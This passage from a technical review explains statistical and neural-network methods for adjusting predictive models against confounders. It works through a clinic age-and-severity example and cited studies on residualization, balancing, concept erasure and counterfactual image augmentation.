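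The error of re-estimated residuals depends on the square of the correlation, so it is the same at 0.6 and −0.6. Residuals that use the training coefficient have a lower error than the counterfactual scores at −0.6. They subtract 0.3A too much, but this happens to help at −0.6 because older patients are less sick there. If the correlation rose to 0.9 instead, their error would be 0.88.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves a related general result. Suppose an outcome becomes more common in one group, but the inputs for a given group and outcome stay the same. A representation that is independent of group given the outcome stays that way, but one that is independent of group overall does not. At the clinic, the residual computed with the training coefficient has a covariance with age of 0, −0.3 and −0.6 in the three populations. The adjusted score stays unrelated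 to age among equally sick patients.

The adjustment keeps the error stable, but it adds the most error when the population does not change, raising it from 0.45 to 0.58. The raw score's error is about 0.68 − 0.37r, where r is the correlation, so the raw model has the lower error until the correlation drops below 0.25. A clinic that expects a modest drift, say from 0.6 to 0.4, would do better to leave the scores alone. The adjustment protects against a large change in the correlation or a reversal.

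### Matching and weighting

Matching and weighting change how much each training case counts but leave its inputs unchanged. Matching discards cases until each combination of confounder and outcome has the desired share of the data. Inverse probability weighting keeps every case but gives more weight to combinations that are rare in the records, such as older patients with mild disease.

Both work well when the future population is known, because the analyst can make the training data match it.

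When the target population is unknown, analysts usually balance the data so that the confounder and outcome are unrelated. In studies of health data from phones, many researchers match the test set too. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that doing so estimates how well a stable model could perform but doesn't produce one, because the inputs of future patients will still contain the confounder's effect. If our clinic weighted its records to make the correlation zero and fitted a model to the raw scores, the errors in the three populations would be 0.46, 0.67 and 0.88, hardly better than with no adjustment.

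The result changes if the clinic balances its records and also gives the model age as an input. In the balanced data, least squares gives

Predicted severity = 0.83X − 0.33A = 0.83(X − 0.4A)

This is exactly the counterfactual model. It also explains why 0.58 is the lowest possible error at a correlation of zero (last row of the table). Balancing alone fails because the model cannot remove the effect of age from a new patient's score. In the linear case, regression uses the data more efficiently, since it neither discards patients nor relies on a few heavily weighted ones, but balancing doesn't require an equation for the score.

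Balancing did better in a benchmark of text classifiers by Tan and colleagues, where the models could not use the confounder's value for new cases. The tasks were detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting death in hospital and detecting hate speech. In training, the outcome was about four times as common in one source of text as in the other, and in the main test this imbalance was reversed. Tan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy in the group where it was least accurate. This accuracy averaged 0.57 with ordinary training, 0.64 with balancing by duplicating scarce cases and 0.65 with balancing by discarding surplus ones. Fifteen more elaborate methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.62.

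The two sets of findings are compatible. Text has many features, and some indicate little except the source, so a model trained on balanced data can learn to ignore them. A model given a single symptom score that mixes age and disease can't do this because it has no separate age feature to ignore. Even so, balancing left accuracy at 0.47 in the worst group on the hospital deaths task. Balancing also becomes difficult when confounders have many rare categories, and Tan and colleagues regard continuous confounders as an open problem for this field. The clinic's regression handles a continuous confounder directly if the confounder's effect is linear.

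### Simulations with nine test sets

Chaibub Neto and colleagues checked their derivation on simulated data with five inputs and one confounder. In each of 1,000 replications, they drew new coefficients and generated 1,000 training cases in which the confounder and outcome had a covariance of 0.8. They then tested the models on nine sets of 1,000 cases, in which the covariance fell from 0.8 to −0.8 in steps of 0.2.

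The average error stayed the same across all nine sets when both training and test inputs were adjusted, but it changed from set to set when only the training inputs were adjusted or no adjustment was made. The confounder's variance also rose from 1 to 3 across the sets, so the correlation in the ninth was −0.46, a milder reversal than the covariance suggests. In a second experiment, the outcome's variance rose from 1 to 3 instead. The fully adjusted model's error then changed too, as the formula predicts, but less than the other models' errors.

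A third experiment used a binary confounder and a binary outcome. The two had the same value in 90 per cent of training cases, and this share fell to 10 per cent by the ninth test set. The measure was AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. Subbaswamy and Saria also used AUROC, but the derivation does not cover it. Adjusting both the training and test inputs again gave more stable results than adjusting only the training inputs, matching the training cases or doing nothing.

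In a similar experiment, Chaibub Neto compared counterfactual inputs with residuals, using one input and 10,000 cases in each set. The error varied widely across the nine test sets with residuals but was nearly constant with counterfactual inputs. He again fitted the residuals to training and test data together, which can lower or raise the error. For example, if our clinic pooled equal numbers of patients from its own records and from the hospital with the reversed association, age and severity would be unrelated in the pool. A regression on age alone would then happen to return the correct coefficient, 0.4.

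All these simulations keep the equation for the inputs fixed, so they confirm the algebra but can't show how often that equation stays fixed in real populations.

### Parkinson's disease and a reversed age association

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also used accelerometer recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, to distinguish people with the disease from people without it. They grouped age, an important confounder, into young, middle-aged and senior. Their inputs were features that a neural network had extracted from the recordings. The network came from the team that finished second in a public competition on this problem.

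They split the data 100 times. Each time they first set aside 900 cases in which the association between age and diagnosis was the reverse of the one in the full data. They divided the rest into 2,933 training cases and 901 test cases with the same association as the training set. Logistic regression then made the predictions under five treatments of the data:

- counterfactual adjustment of training and test features
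- counterfactual adjustment of training features only
- matching of the training cases by age group and diagnosis
- approximate inverse probability weighting, which oversampled training cases until age and diagnosis were unrelated
- no adjustment

The unadjusted model had the highest AUROC on test cases with the same association as the training data, because age strengthened the link between the features and the diagnosis. Its AUROC also fell the most when the association reversed. The model with both sets of features adjusted had a considerably smaller drop than any of the others, including those trained on matched or weighted data.

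This is the best evidence so far that adjusting new cases matters with real measurements. But the researchers created the shift by choosing cases according to age group and diagnosis within one study, so the features of people with the same age group and diagnosis should not have changed. Setting aside the cases that went against the trend would also have strengthened the association in the remaining cases, making this a severe test for a model that relies on age. The study doesn't show what happens when a model is used at a new clinic with different phones or a different way of recording.

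### Confounder values that are missing, noisy or off limits

The formula requires the new patient's confounder value, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues acknowledge. They expect this to be less of a problem in diagnosis, since hospitals usually record age and sex. If a patient's age is missing and the clinic fills in the average, the formula subtracts nothing, so the table's second row applies again. Guessing age from the symptom score would not work either, because the relation between the two, 0.4 + 0.5r, changes with the population.

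Noisy values do less harm at prediction time than in training. Suppose the clinic estimated θ from accurate records, but random error accounts for a fifth of the variance in new patients' recorded ages. This adds noise to each adjusted score and raises the prediction error from 0.58 to 0.61 in every population. If the training records are equally inaccurate, the coefficient falls to 0.29. The error is then 0.54 in the original population and 0.67 after the reversal, so the predictions are no longer stable across populations.

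The confounder's value may also be recorded but illegal to use. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, so an employer could not subtract θ̂A from an applicant's score when A is race or sex. The employer could still use A to choose or train a model, subject to other law.

Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, need the confounder, or a substitute related to it, only during training. They look for combinations of the inputs that are independent of the confounder given the outcome. In their toy example,

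X₁ = A + noise

X₂ = Y − A + noise

The first input contains no information about the outcome Y, but adding it to the second input, X₂, cancels A and leaves Y plus noise. If Y has variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.1, the sum predicts Y with an error of 0.17. If A were known, adding it to X₂ instead would reduce the error to 0.09.

This requires inputs that contain the confounder and the outcome in clearly different proportions. The clinic's symptom score contains 0.5Y + 0.4A and its fatigue score 0.35Y + 0.22A. Subtracting 0.22 times the symptom score from 0.4 times the fatigue score removes age but leaves only 0.03Y, so the combination would be nearly useless for diagnosis.

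### When the symptoms change too

The formula also relies on P(X | A, Y) staying the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as most plausible when populations differ in baseline risk or exposure.

At the clinic, how the predictions worsen depends on which part of the equation changes. If a new version of the symptom test doubled age's effect to 0.8, subtracting 0.4A would leave 0.4A in the score, and the errors would be those in the table's second row. If the new test instead halved the disease's effect, the predictions would be poor, with an error of 0.87 whatever the correlation between age and severity.

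Some methods adapt the model to each population instead of aiming for a single stable model. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) estimates the new joint distribution of outcome and confounder from unlabelled cases, and reports better results than methods that aim for invariance on image and text datasets, including chest X-rays. The clinic could similarly estimate r, the correlation between age and severity, from the covariance between score and age, which is 0.4 + 0.5r. A covariance of 0.1 at a new hospital implies that r is −0.6. A model that takes age as an input and is adapted to that correlation has an error of 0.44 instead of 0.58.

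But the same data could have another explanation. Suppose the correlation is still 0.6, and age lowers the score on the new hospital's test by 0.2 instead of raising it by 0.4. The covariance between score and age is again 0.1, and the variance of the score is 0.52 in both cases. If the variables are normally distributed, we can't tell the two explanations apart from the scores and ages alone. Under the second explanation, the adapted and counterfactual models would both do badly, with errors of 1.88 and 1.18, and the raw model would do best, at 0.72.

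Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, points out that a good match to the new inputs can't verify the assumption, and shows what can go wrong with real instruments. The study used 7,344 hourly observations to predict carbon monoxide levels from five cheap sensors, with temperature and humidity as the confounders. It aimed for prediction intervals that contain the true level 90 per cent of the time. The method used unlabelled readings to estimate how pollution had changed, assuming that the sensors still responded the same way to the same pollution level and weather.

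When Choi created shifts that respected this assumption, the adapted intervals contained the true pollution level 90.1 per cent of the time, compared with 86.1 per cent without adaptation. Coverage was much lower under real shifts. From spring to autumn, it was 70.8 per cent with adaptation and 75.1 per cent without; from one year to the next, it was 49.1 per cent with adaptation and 43.7 per cent without. Intervals calibrated on pollution measurements from the new period reached 89.9 and 88.6 per cent respectively, so collecting a modest set of new labels may help more than adapting the intervals without them.

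Adapting can do harm even when the population has not changed. Choi calculates that, with a weak sensor and 2,000 unlabelled readings, estimating a new mean and variance for the outcome lowers coverage from 90 to about 84 per cent.

The air-quality results don't show why the seasonal transfers failed. The sensors may have drifted, or the cause may be that Choi sorted the weather into four broad categories, splitting temperature at 20°C and humidity at 50 per cent. If autumn days within a category differ from spring days, the readings for that category change even if the sensors haven't. The same could happen with the three age groups in the Parkinson's study. If the senior patients at a new clinic were much older than those in the training data, subtracting the average effect estimated for the original seniors would remove too little, so it is safer to record and adjust for age in years.

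## Nonlinear relations and features learned by neural networks

Even with age recorded in years, the clinic's regression adds the same amount to the predicted symptom score for every extra year. If the youngest and oldest patients both score higher than those in between, a straight line can't describe the effect of age, and subtracting the fitted line may leave most or all of the confounding in place.

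### A squared effect

Suppose age (A) has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q = (A² − 1)/√2. Q increases with distance from the average age, and it also has mean 0 and variance 1. Putting Q in place of A in the clinic's equations gives

Y = 0.6Q + noise of variance 0.64

X = 0.5Y + 0.4Q + noise of variance 0.35

The score's covariance with severity is still 0.74, of which 0.24 is spurious. But Q is the same for patients one standard deviation above and below the average age, so age has no linear correlation with Q, severity or the score. Regressing the score on age and severity gives a coefficient of 0 for age and 0.74 for severity. The clinic therefore subtracts nothing, and the adjusted score contains all of the original confounding. The partial correlation between score and age, a common check for leftover confounding, would also be 0.

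The lowest point of a real curve is unlikely to fall exactly at the average age. If it fell one standard deviation below the average, a straight line would account for two thirds of the variance in the squared term. The linear adjustment would remove about 0.13 of the spurious covariance and leave 0.11.

Chaibub Neto used squared terms like these in his misspecified simulations with a continuous outcome. He drew the confounders' averages at random between −3 and 3, so a straight line could fit the squared effect well in some datasets and hardly at all in others. This probably explains why the confounding left after linear adjustment varied so much between datasets.

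### Additive models

The clinic could recover the coefficient exactly by using Q in the regression, but only if it knew the shape of the effect. An additive model estimates the shape from the data. With two confounders, it is

X = μ + f(Y) + g₁(A₁) + g₂(A₂) + noise

where f, g₁ and g₂ are smooth curves. After fitting them to the training data, the clinic subtracts only the confounders' curves:

X_c = X − ĝ₁(A₁) − ĝ₂(A₂)

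For a new patient, the method evaluates each curve at that patient's confounder value, so it still doesn't require the severity. The estimates are unreliable at ages that were rare in the training data.

The model also needs a curve for the outcome. If the score rose with the square of severity and the model fit only a straight line for severity, the curve for age would include some of the disease's effect.

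When the true equations were linear, the more flexible additive models in Chaibub Neto's simulations gave nearly the same errors as linear regression with 10,000 training cases. In the misspecified simulations, removing most of the leftover confounding raised the prediction error, because that confounding had been helping the predictions. Similarly, in the example with Q, the error is 0.45 with the failed linear adjustment and 0.58 with a correct curve. An analyst who chose between them by their accuracy on patients from the same clinic would pick the linear adjustment, even though it removed none of the confounding.

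Additive models can't represent interactions. Suppose each standard deviation of age adds 0.6 to the scores of severely ill patients and nothing to the scores of mildly ill patients. If the two groups are equally large and have the same spread of ages, the model estimates an effect of 0.3 for everyone. Subtracting this estimate leaves an effect of 0.3 among the severely ill and creates an effect of −0.3 among the mildly ill. Adding a product of age and severity to the regression would describe the training data correctly, but the amount to subtract from a new patient's score would depend on severity, which is what the clinic wants to predict.

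### Adjusting the last layer of a network

An additive model for each pixel would not work well for images, because a confounder such as the background of a photograph can affect thousands of pixels, and its effect on each one depends on where the objects are. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) therefore adjusts features that a neural network has learned from the images.

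A neural network processes an image in layers of units, each of which calculates a number from the previous layer's output. The last hidden layer reduces the image to a short list of numbers, and the output layer turns these into a probability for each label. The method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the images and labels in the usual way.
2. Run every training and test image through the network and record the values of the units in the last hidden layer.
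3. In the training data, regress each unit's value on the label and the confounders. Subtract the estimated confounder terms from the unit's value for both training and test images.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the adjusted training features, and use it to classify the adjusted test features.

Nobody has to retrain the network, and the adjustment doesn't use the test labels. It does need the confounder's value for each new image.

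The case for using linear regression in the third step rests on the output layer. This layer applies a function called softmax, which for two labels amounts to

P(Y = 1 | H) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁H₁ + … + w_kH_k)))

where H₁ to H_k are the values of the last hidden units. This is a logistic regression, so an accurate network must have learned features that a linear rule can use to separate the labels. Chaibub Neto concludes that simple linear models are enough to remove the confounding from them.

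That conclusion doesn't follow. The adjustment predicts each feature from the label and confounder, whereas softmax predicts the label from the features. With only two labels, the label's part of the adjustment is the difference between two averages, and a straight line fits any two averages perfectly, even if the network is untrained. The method also needs the confounder to have a linear effect on each feature, of the same size for both labels, which softmax training doesn't ensure.

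A single unit can show the problem. Suppose images are red or green and have label 0 or 1, with both colours and both labels equally common. A unit has the value 1 for red images with label 1 and 0 for all others. However strongly colour and label are associated, short of perfectly, the regression estimates the effect of being red as 0.5. The adjustment then gives these values:

| | Green | Red |
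|---|---|---|
| Label 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Label 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The adjustment leaves colour affecting the unit for both labels, including label 0, where it had no effect before. The softmax argument doesn't rule out such units, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works.

### Coloured digits

Chaibub Neto tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 had one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other. In the training set, he coloured 98 per cent of the low digits green and 98 per cent of the high digits red. He then made six test sets in which colour and label matched in this way for 98, 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the digits. The network's last hidden layer had 16 units. He repeated the experiment 100 times with new colourings.

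The network's accuracy fell steadily without adjustment as the agreement between colour and label weakened, but stayed high in all six test sets with adjusted features. The unadjusted network did better in the sets with 98 and 90 per cent agreement, where colour still predicted the label well.

This success also depended on the network having learned more than colour. A rule based on colour alone would have been right for 98 per cent of the training images, but if the network had learned only that rule, subtracting colour's effect would have left nothing to classify with. It must therefore have learned something about the digits' shapes. The size of the dataset also helped. Colour and label had a correlation of 0.96, so the 60,000 training images gave only about as much information on colour's effect as 4,700 would have if the two had been unrelated. With the same correlation, a clinical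 study of a few hundred scans would have too little information to estimate a confounder's effect reliably.

A third set of networks was trained on balanced data, in which each combination of colour and label made up a quarter of the images. Their accuracy fell less than that of the unadjusted networks but considerably more than that of the networks using adjusted features. One reason is that balancing leaves the colour in new images, as it left age in new patients' scores. But the comparison may also have understated how well balancing works. The rare combinations had only 600 images each, and Chaibub Neto added 24 randomly rotated copies of each image. Among the unrotated images in the balanced set, colour therefore still matched the label about 96 per cent of the time. A network that could recognise rotation could still use colour to classify unrotated digits, which were the only kind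 in the test sets.

Strictly speaking, colour was a mediator in this experiment, because each image's colour depended on its label. The calculation is the same for a mediator, and removing colour's effect lost no useful signal because the colours were arbitrary. Colour also had only two values, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method handles a curved effect of something like age. The Parkinson's study described earlier, which also adjusted features from a neural network, didn't test this either, because it divided age into three groups.

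### Metadata Normalization

*Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adds the regression to the network as a layer, so that the network trains on adjusted features from the start. The basic layer regresses each feature on the confounders, which the paper calls metadata, and passes on the residual. This is ordinary residualization, and it loses signal in the same way. When the metadata are associated with the label, the layer also includes the label in the regression and subtracts only the metadata's part, which is the clinic's X − θ̂A applied to a learned feature.

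Networks usually learn from small batches, which makes the coefficients hard to estimate. Lu and colleagues tested this on simulated images of two groups. The brightness of some patches distinguished the groups, and the brightness of another patch was the metadata. Because the groups overlapped, a classifier that ignored the metadata could be right at most 83.3 per cent of the time. An ordinary network reached 94.1 per cent by using the metadata as well. With the new layer at several points in the network, accuracy was 89.5 per cent for batches of 200 images and 83.4 per cent for batches of 2,000, so the layer worked only with the large batches.

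Lu and colleagues also compared adjusting several layers with adjusting only one near the output. They measured the remaining dependence with the squared distance correlation, which detects curved relations and is 0 only when two variables are independent. With batches of 2,000, it was 0.003 when several layers were adjusted, 0.028 when only one was, and 0.479 for a network with no normalization. They suggest that a series of linear adjustments may gradually remove nonlinear effects, because each layer of the network transforms what the previous adjustment missed.

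Later versions deal with the batch problem. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) replaces the exact regression with a penalty during training and reports consistent results at all batch sizes. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) updates the regression coefficients as each new example arrives. Its layer includes the label in the regression and also works in vision transformers, a widely used type of image network that doesn't suit the original method.

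One of their tests used 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, with age as the confounder. The network learned in five stages, starting with younger patients and moving to older ones. A single adjustment just before the output lowered the squared distance correlation with age from 0.086 to 0.048, and accuracy fell from 71 to 69 per cent. These differences are small compared with the variation between test sets. Adding adjustments to every block of the transformer reduced accuracy to 55 per cent or less, and the correlation with age was 0.074 or higher. Adjusting many layers helped with the simulated images, but it evidently doesn't help every network.

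Shah and colleagues also predicted sex from the brain scans of 10,686 children, with stage of puberty as the confounder. Among girls, the squared distance correlation between the network's features and puberty was 0.022 without adjustment and 0.024 when puberty was regressed out of the pixels beforehand. The new layer reduced it to 0.009, while accuracy fell from 86.9 to 85.1 per cent. The original Metadata Normalization layer, limited to batches of 128, raised the correlation to 0.062. These results are fair evidence for adjusting features rather than pixels, but they show that a badly estimated adjustment can leave features more correlated with the confounder than no adjustment would.

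### Linear concept removal

The clinic must know a new patient's age to subtract θ̂A from the patient's score. Linear concept removal doesn't require this. It applies one fixed transformation to all embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network produces for images or texts. Afterward, no linear classifier can predict an unwanted concept, such as gender, from the embeddings. This is true exactly when every transformed feature has zero covariance with the concept. LEACE (2023) achieves this while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

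Like residualization, concept removal makes the overall covariance zero, so it can discard useful signal in the same way. It also removes a whole direction from the data. The clinic's symptom and fatigue scores have covariances of 0.70 and 0.43 with age. Up to scaling, the only linear combination of them that has zero covariance with age is 0.43 times the symptom score minus 0.70 times the fatigue score. Its covariance with severity is −0.02, so erasing age from the two scores would leave almost nothing useful for diagnosis. Losing a direction matters less in an embedding with hundreds of features, but the loss is still serious if the concept and the outcome affect the features in similar ways.

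Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit this damage with a method called SPLICE. It requires the transformation P to remove the covariance with the concept A while preserving the covariance with the outcome Y:

P Cov(X, A) = 0 and P Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

They also prove that the second condition often makes no difference. SPLICE and LEACE give identical predictions if one fits a new linear classifier to the transformed embeddings without penalizing large coefficients. This is because both remove the same direction, and the new classifier can compensate for any other difference between them. At the clinic, each would leave only the nearly useless combination of symptom and fatigue.

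SPLICE can help when the classifier has such a penalty or when nobody refits the output layer, as is usual with large language models. Holstege and colleagues studied how strongly the Llama models associate professions with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, and keep facts, such as waitresses being women. In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88 and SPLICE to 0.82. For the factual score, the factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE but only to 13.4 with SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLICE raised the factor for the factual score from 15.7 to 24.3, so the model's behaviour can change even when a covariance is kept fixed.

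### Overall or within each label

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no linear method can avoid the underlying conflict. For a two-valued outcome and confounder, a feature's covariance with the confounder has two parts:

Cov(X, A) = average covariance among cases with the same outcome + d × Cov(X, Y)

Here d is the difference in the confounder's prevalence between the two outcomes. If the confounder and outcome are associated and the feature has a linear relation to the outcome, the last term is not zero, so the overall covariance and the covariances within each outcome can't all be zero. The clinic's counterfactual score is an example, since its covariance of 0.30 with age comes entirely from severity.

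He and colleagues change LEACE to remove the covariance within each outcome instead, and call the result TC-LEACE. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Where it removes covariance with the confounder | Uses the outcome in fitting | Needs the confounder for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer adjustment | Among cases with the same outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Metadata Normalization, without label | Overall | No | Yes |
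| Metadata Normalization, with label | Among cases with the same outcome | Yes | Yes |
| LEACE | Overall | No | No |
| SPLICE | Overall | Yes | No |
| TC-LEACE | Among cases with the same outcome | Yes | No |

One test of TC-LEACE used 19,237 chest X-rays, represented by embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on such images. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 with the original embeddings, 0.73 after LEACE and 0.87 after TC-LEACE. Some of the original performance came from recognising the tubes, but the AUROC on images without tubes was also lower after LEACE (0.81) than after TC-LEACE (0.85). On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the advantage of TC-LEACE was small and not statistically significant after correction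 for multiple tests.

Neither method removed the nonlinear information. He and colleagues applied LEACE to face embeddings from four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. A linear classifier could then barely detect the erased attribute in new images, with an average AUROC of about 0.55, but a small neural network still detected it with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90. Training another neural network on linearly adjusted features may therefore bring the confounding back, which is a good reason to use logistic regression as the final predictor, as Chaibub Neto does.

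Residualizing the X-ray embeddings made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It raised a neural network's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the original embeddings, depending on the model that produced them. The clinic's residuals similarly gave age a new, negative effect among equally sick patients. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) finds a similar problem in language data. Most of the methods it compares on a dataset of short biographies hide the concept from linear classifiers overall but leave it easy to detect among people with the same task label.

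*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also from 2026, presents a nonlinear removal method that trains a network to reconstruct embeddings from a representation that is independent of the concept. It reports a better balance between erasure and usefulness across several language models. However, a nonlinear version of the proof by He and colleagues shows that if the concept and outcome are associated, a representation that is fully independent of the concept and still predicts the outcome must depend on the concept among cases with the same outcome. For a diagnosis, that means treating equally sick patients differently according to the confounder.

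## Counterfactual images made with generative models

The adjustments described so far subtract a confounder's effect from a number, such as a symptom score or the value of a unit in a network. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, can change the image itself. It can use a 70-year-old patient's brain scan to estimate what the scan would have looked like if the patient had been 50 with the same disease. The researcher then adds the new scan to the training set with the original diagnosis, so the classifier learns from examples of the disease at both ages.

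### Encode, change, decode

The generator takes two kinds of input: an image's recorded attributes, including the label and the confounder, and noise that accounts for everything else in the image. After training the generator, the researcher processes each image in four steps:

1. Encode the image by finding the noise that, together with its real attributes, reproduces it.
2. Change the value of the confounder, keeping the label and the noise.
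3. Decode the changed attributes and the noise into a new image.
4. Add the new image to the training set with the old image's label.

The first three steps are Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, showed how to carry them out for images by using neural networks as the equations of a structural causal model. An encoder network compresses the image into a short code z. A decoder network then uses the code and the attributes to compute a mean value μ for every pixel. In the version they used for their experiments,

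new image = old image + μ(z, new attributes) − μ(z, old attributes)

The decoder's output is often blurry, but the formula uses it only to compute the change, so the new image keeps the original's fine detail.

For the clinic's symptom score, the two means differ by θ times the change in age, so the new score is X + θ(a′ − A), where a′ is the new age. Setting a′ to 0 for everyone gives X − θA, the counterfactual input from the regression method. The clinic's older patient, whose age is 1.5 standard deviations above average, has a score of 1.2. At an age one standard deviation below average, the same patient would score 1.2 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.2. The clinic would add a second record with this score and the patient's actual severity of 0.4.

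Pawlowski and colleagues first tested their method on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were also brighter. Because they had written this rule, they could compute the correct counterfactual images. When they increased the stroke thickness by two units, the average error per pixel was 17.6 for the full causal model, 31.8 for a model without the link from thickness to brightness, and 41.6 for a model in which neither attribute affected the image.

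Pawlowski and colleagues then applied the method to brain scans from UK Biobank. Raising a person's age enlarged the brain's fluid-filled cavities and reduced its total volume, while the pattern of folds stayed recognisable. These changes are plausible, but there is no true scan to compare them with. They suggest using a second scan of the same person a few years later as an approximate check.

In the brain model, changing age also changes brain volume, because the graph has an arrow from age to volume. If the graph also had an arrow from age to a disease, changing age would change the disease, and the original diagnosis might no longer fit the new image. To create training images for diagnosis, the researcher must change age while keeping the disease at its original value. The method also requires a record of every attribute in the graph and assumes no hidden confounders. Pawlowski and colleagues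 proposed adding such images to training sets but didn't test whether this improves a classifier.

### Varying the confounder instead of removing its effect

Counterfactual augmentation leaves the confounder's effect in the images but breaks its association with the label, whereas the regression method removes the effect from every input. If the confounder has two values, the researcher can add a copy of each image in which the confounder takes the other value. Each label then has equal numbers of images with each value, however unbalanced the original data were.

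New cases are usually left unaltered, so nobody needs to record the confounder for them, but their inputs still contain its effect. Suppose the clinic adds a counterfactual copy of each patient's record with the sign of age reversed. Age and severity are then uncorrelated in the enlarged training set, but a model fitted to the raw scores makes the same errors in new populations as one fitted to weighted records.

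Counterfactual data can help more with images than with a single score because a classifier can learn to ignore image features that mostly reflect the confounder, as it can with text. Generated images also add variety. Duplicating the few available scans of young patients with severe disease repeats the same faces, skulls or lungs, but a generator can create a young version of every older patient's scan. This helps only if the generated images still show the disease correctly.

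### Generators trained on confounded images

A generator learns from the same confounded data as the classifier. If almost all the severely ill patients are old, the generator has few examples that show which features come from age and which from disease. When a researcher uses it to change the age of a patient in an image, it may also change signs of the disease, which would make the original label wrong.

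In the clinic example, a generator that ignored severity would learn the total association between age and score, 0.7, instead of the direct effect, 0.4. It would change the older patient's score from 1.2 to 1.2 − 0.7 × 2.5 = −0.55. A young patient with the same noise would have that score only if their severity were −1.1, but the new record would still list it as 0.4.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, point out that the task becomes harder as confounding increases. To measure confounding between two attributes, they compare how often a value of one occurs when the other is observed to have a certain value with how often it would occur if someone set the other to that value. They do this in both directions and add the results. In their graph, hidden variables may affect several attributes, but no attribute affects another. The sum then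 simplifies to

confounding = 2 × I(Z₁; Z₂)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one attribute gives about the other. If two equally common colours match two equally common labels in 95 per cent of images, the mutual information is 0.71 bits and the confounding is 1.43. Adding a copy of every image in the other colour reduces it to zero.

This measure depends on the graph. If age causes the disease, the formula also counts that effect as confounding. The measure uses the recorded attributes, so it would be zero even if the generator had changed every digit's shape along with its colour.

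The 2022 method, CONIC, tries to prevent such unwanted changes by choosing its training images carefully. It uses a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that learn to translate between two collections of images. To learn how to turn digits red, for example, it can use one collection of red sevens and another of sevens in other colours. Because all the images are sevens, translating between the collections doesn't require changing the digit. Training also penalises the generators if translating an image there and back doesn't recover the original, which helps preserve everything else. Two other networks, trained beforehand, compare each image before and after the change. One adds a penalty if the colour stays the same, and the other adds a penalty if the digit changes. The trained generator can then recolour other digits.

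Reddy and colleagues tested CONIC on three sets of altered digits, in which colours or textures matched the digit in about 95 per cent of training images. Digits from 0 to 4 were also always thin and the others always thick. CONIC substantially raised accuracy on test sets without these associations. However, the classifier's training also included a penalty that brought its outputs for images with the same label closer together, so the generated images may not explain the whole improvement. The method can't learn to make a 3 thicker while keeping it a 3, because the training set has no thick 3s.

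Another CONIC experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The classifier had to recognise hair colour, and CONIC added 10,000 images of men whose hair it had changed to blond to the training data. Here the edit changed the label and kept the confounder. The test set contained only blond men, so a classifier that called more people blond would have scored higher even if it also misclassified more dark-haired men.

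Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, explain why changing the label's own feature can also work. In their graph, varying either that feature or the confounded ones can break the association. They chose to vary the label's feature because this requires only one kind of edit, however many other attributes are involved. For digits, this means changing the shape, keeping the colours and using the new digit as the label. They trained the generators only on the small part of the data without the spurious association, so that the generators wouldn't learn it.

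The table gives accuracy in per cent. The baselines differ between the two papers, so the results are comparable only within the same year.

| Year | Training data | Coloured digits | Digits with coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original images | 46.4 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| 2022 | With CONIC images | 65.6 | 92.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| 2023 | Original images | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
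| 2023 | With duplicates of unconfounded images | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| 2023 | With images from a conditional GAN | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| 2023 | With images from a diffusion model | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

In 2023 experiments on four datasets, whether augmentation helped depended on the generator. A diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through many small steps, gave the best results on all four. A conditional GAN, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, reduced accuracy compared with adding no new images. Duplicating the unconfounded images worked better than most of the generators, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate methods.

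### Sex and fluid around the lungs

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested augmentation on chest X-rays. They selected training images from CheXpert, a large public collection, to set how strongly sex was associated with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. At a bias level of 0.95, 95 per cent of the men's images were free of effusion and 95 per cent of the women's showed it. At 0.5, sex and effusion were unrelated.

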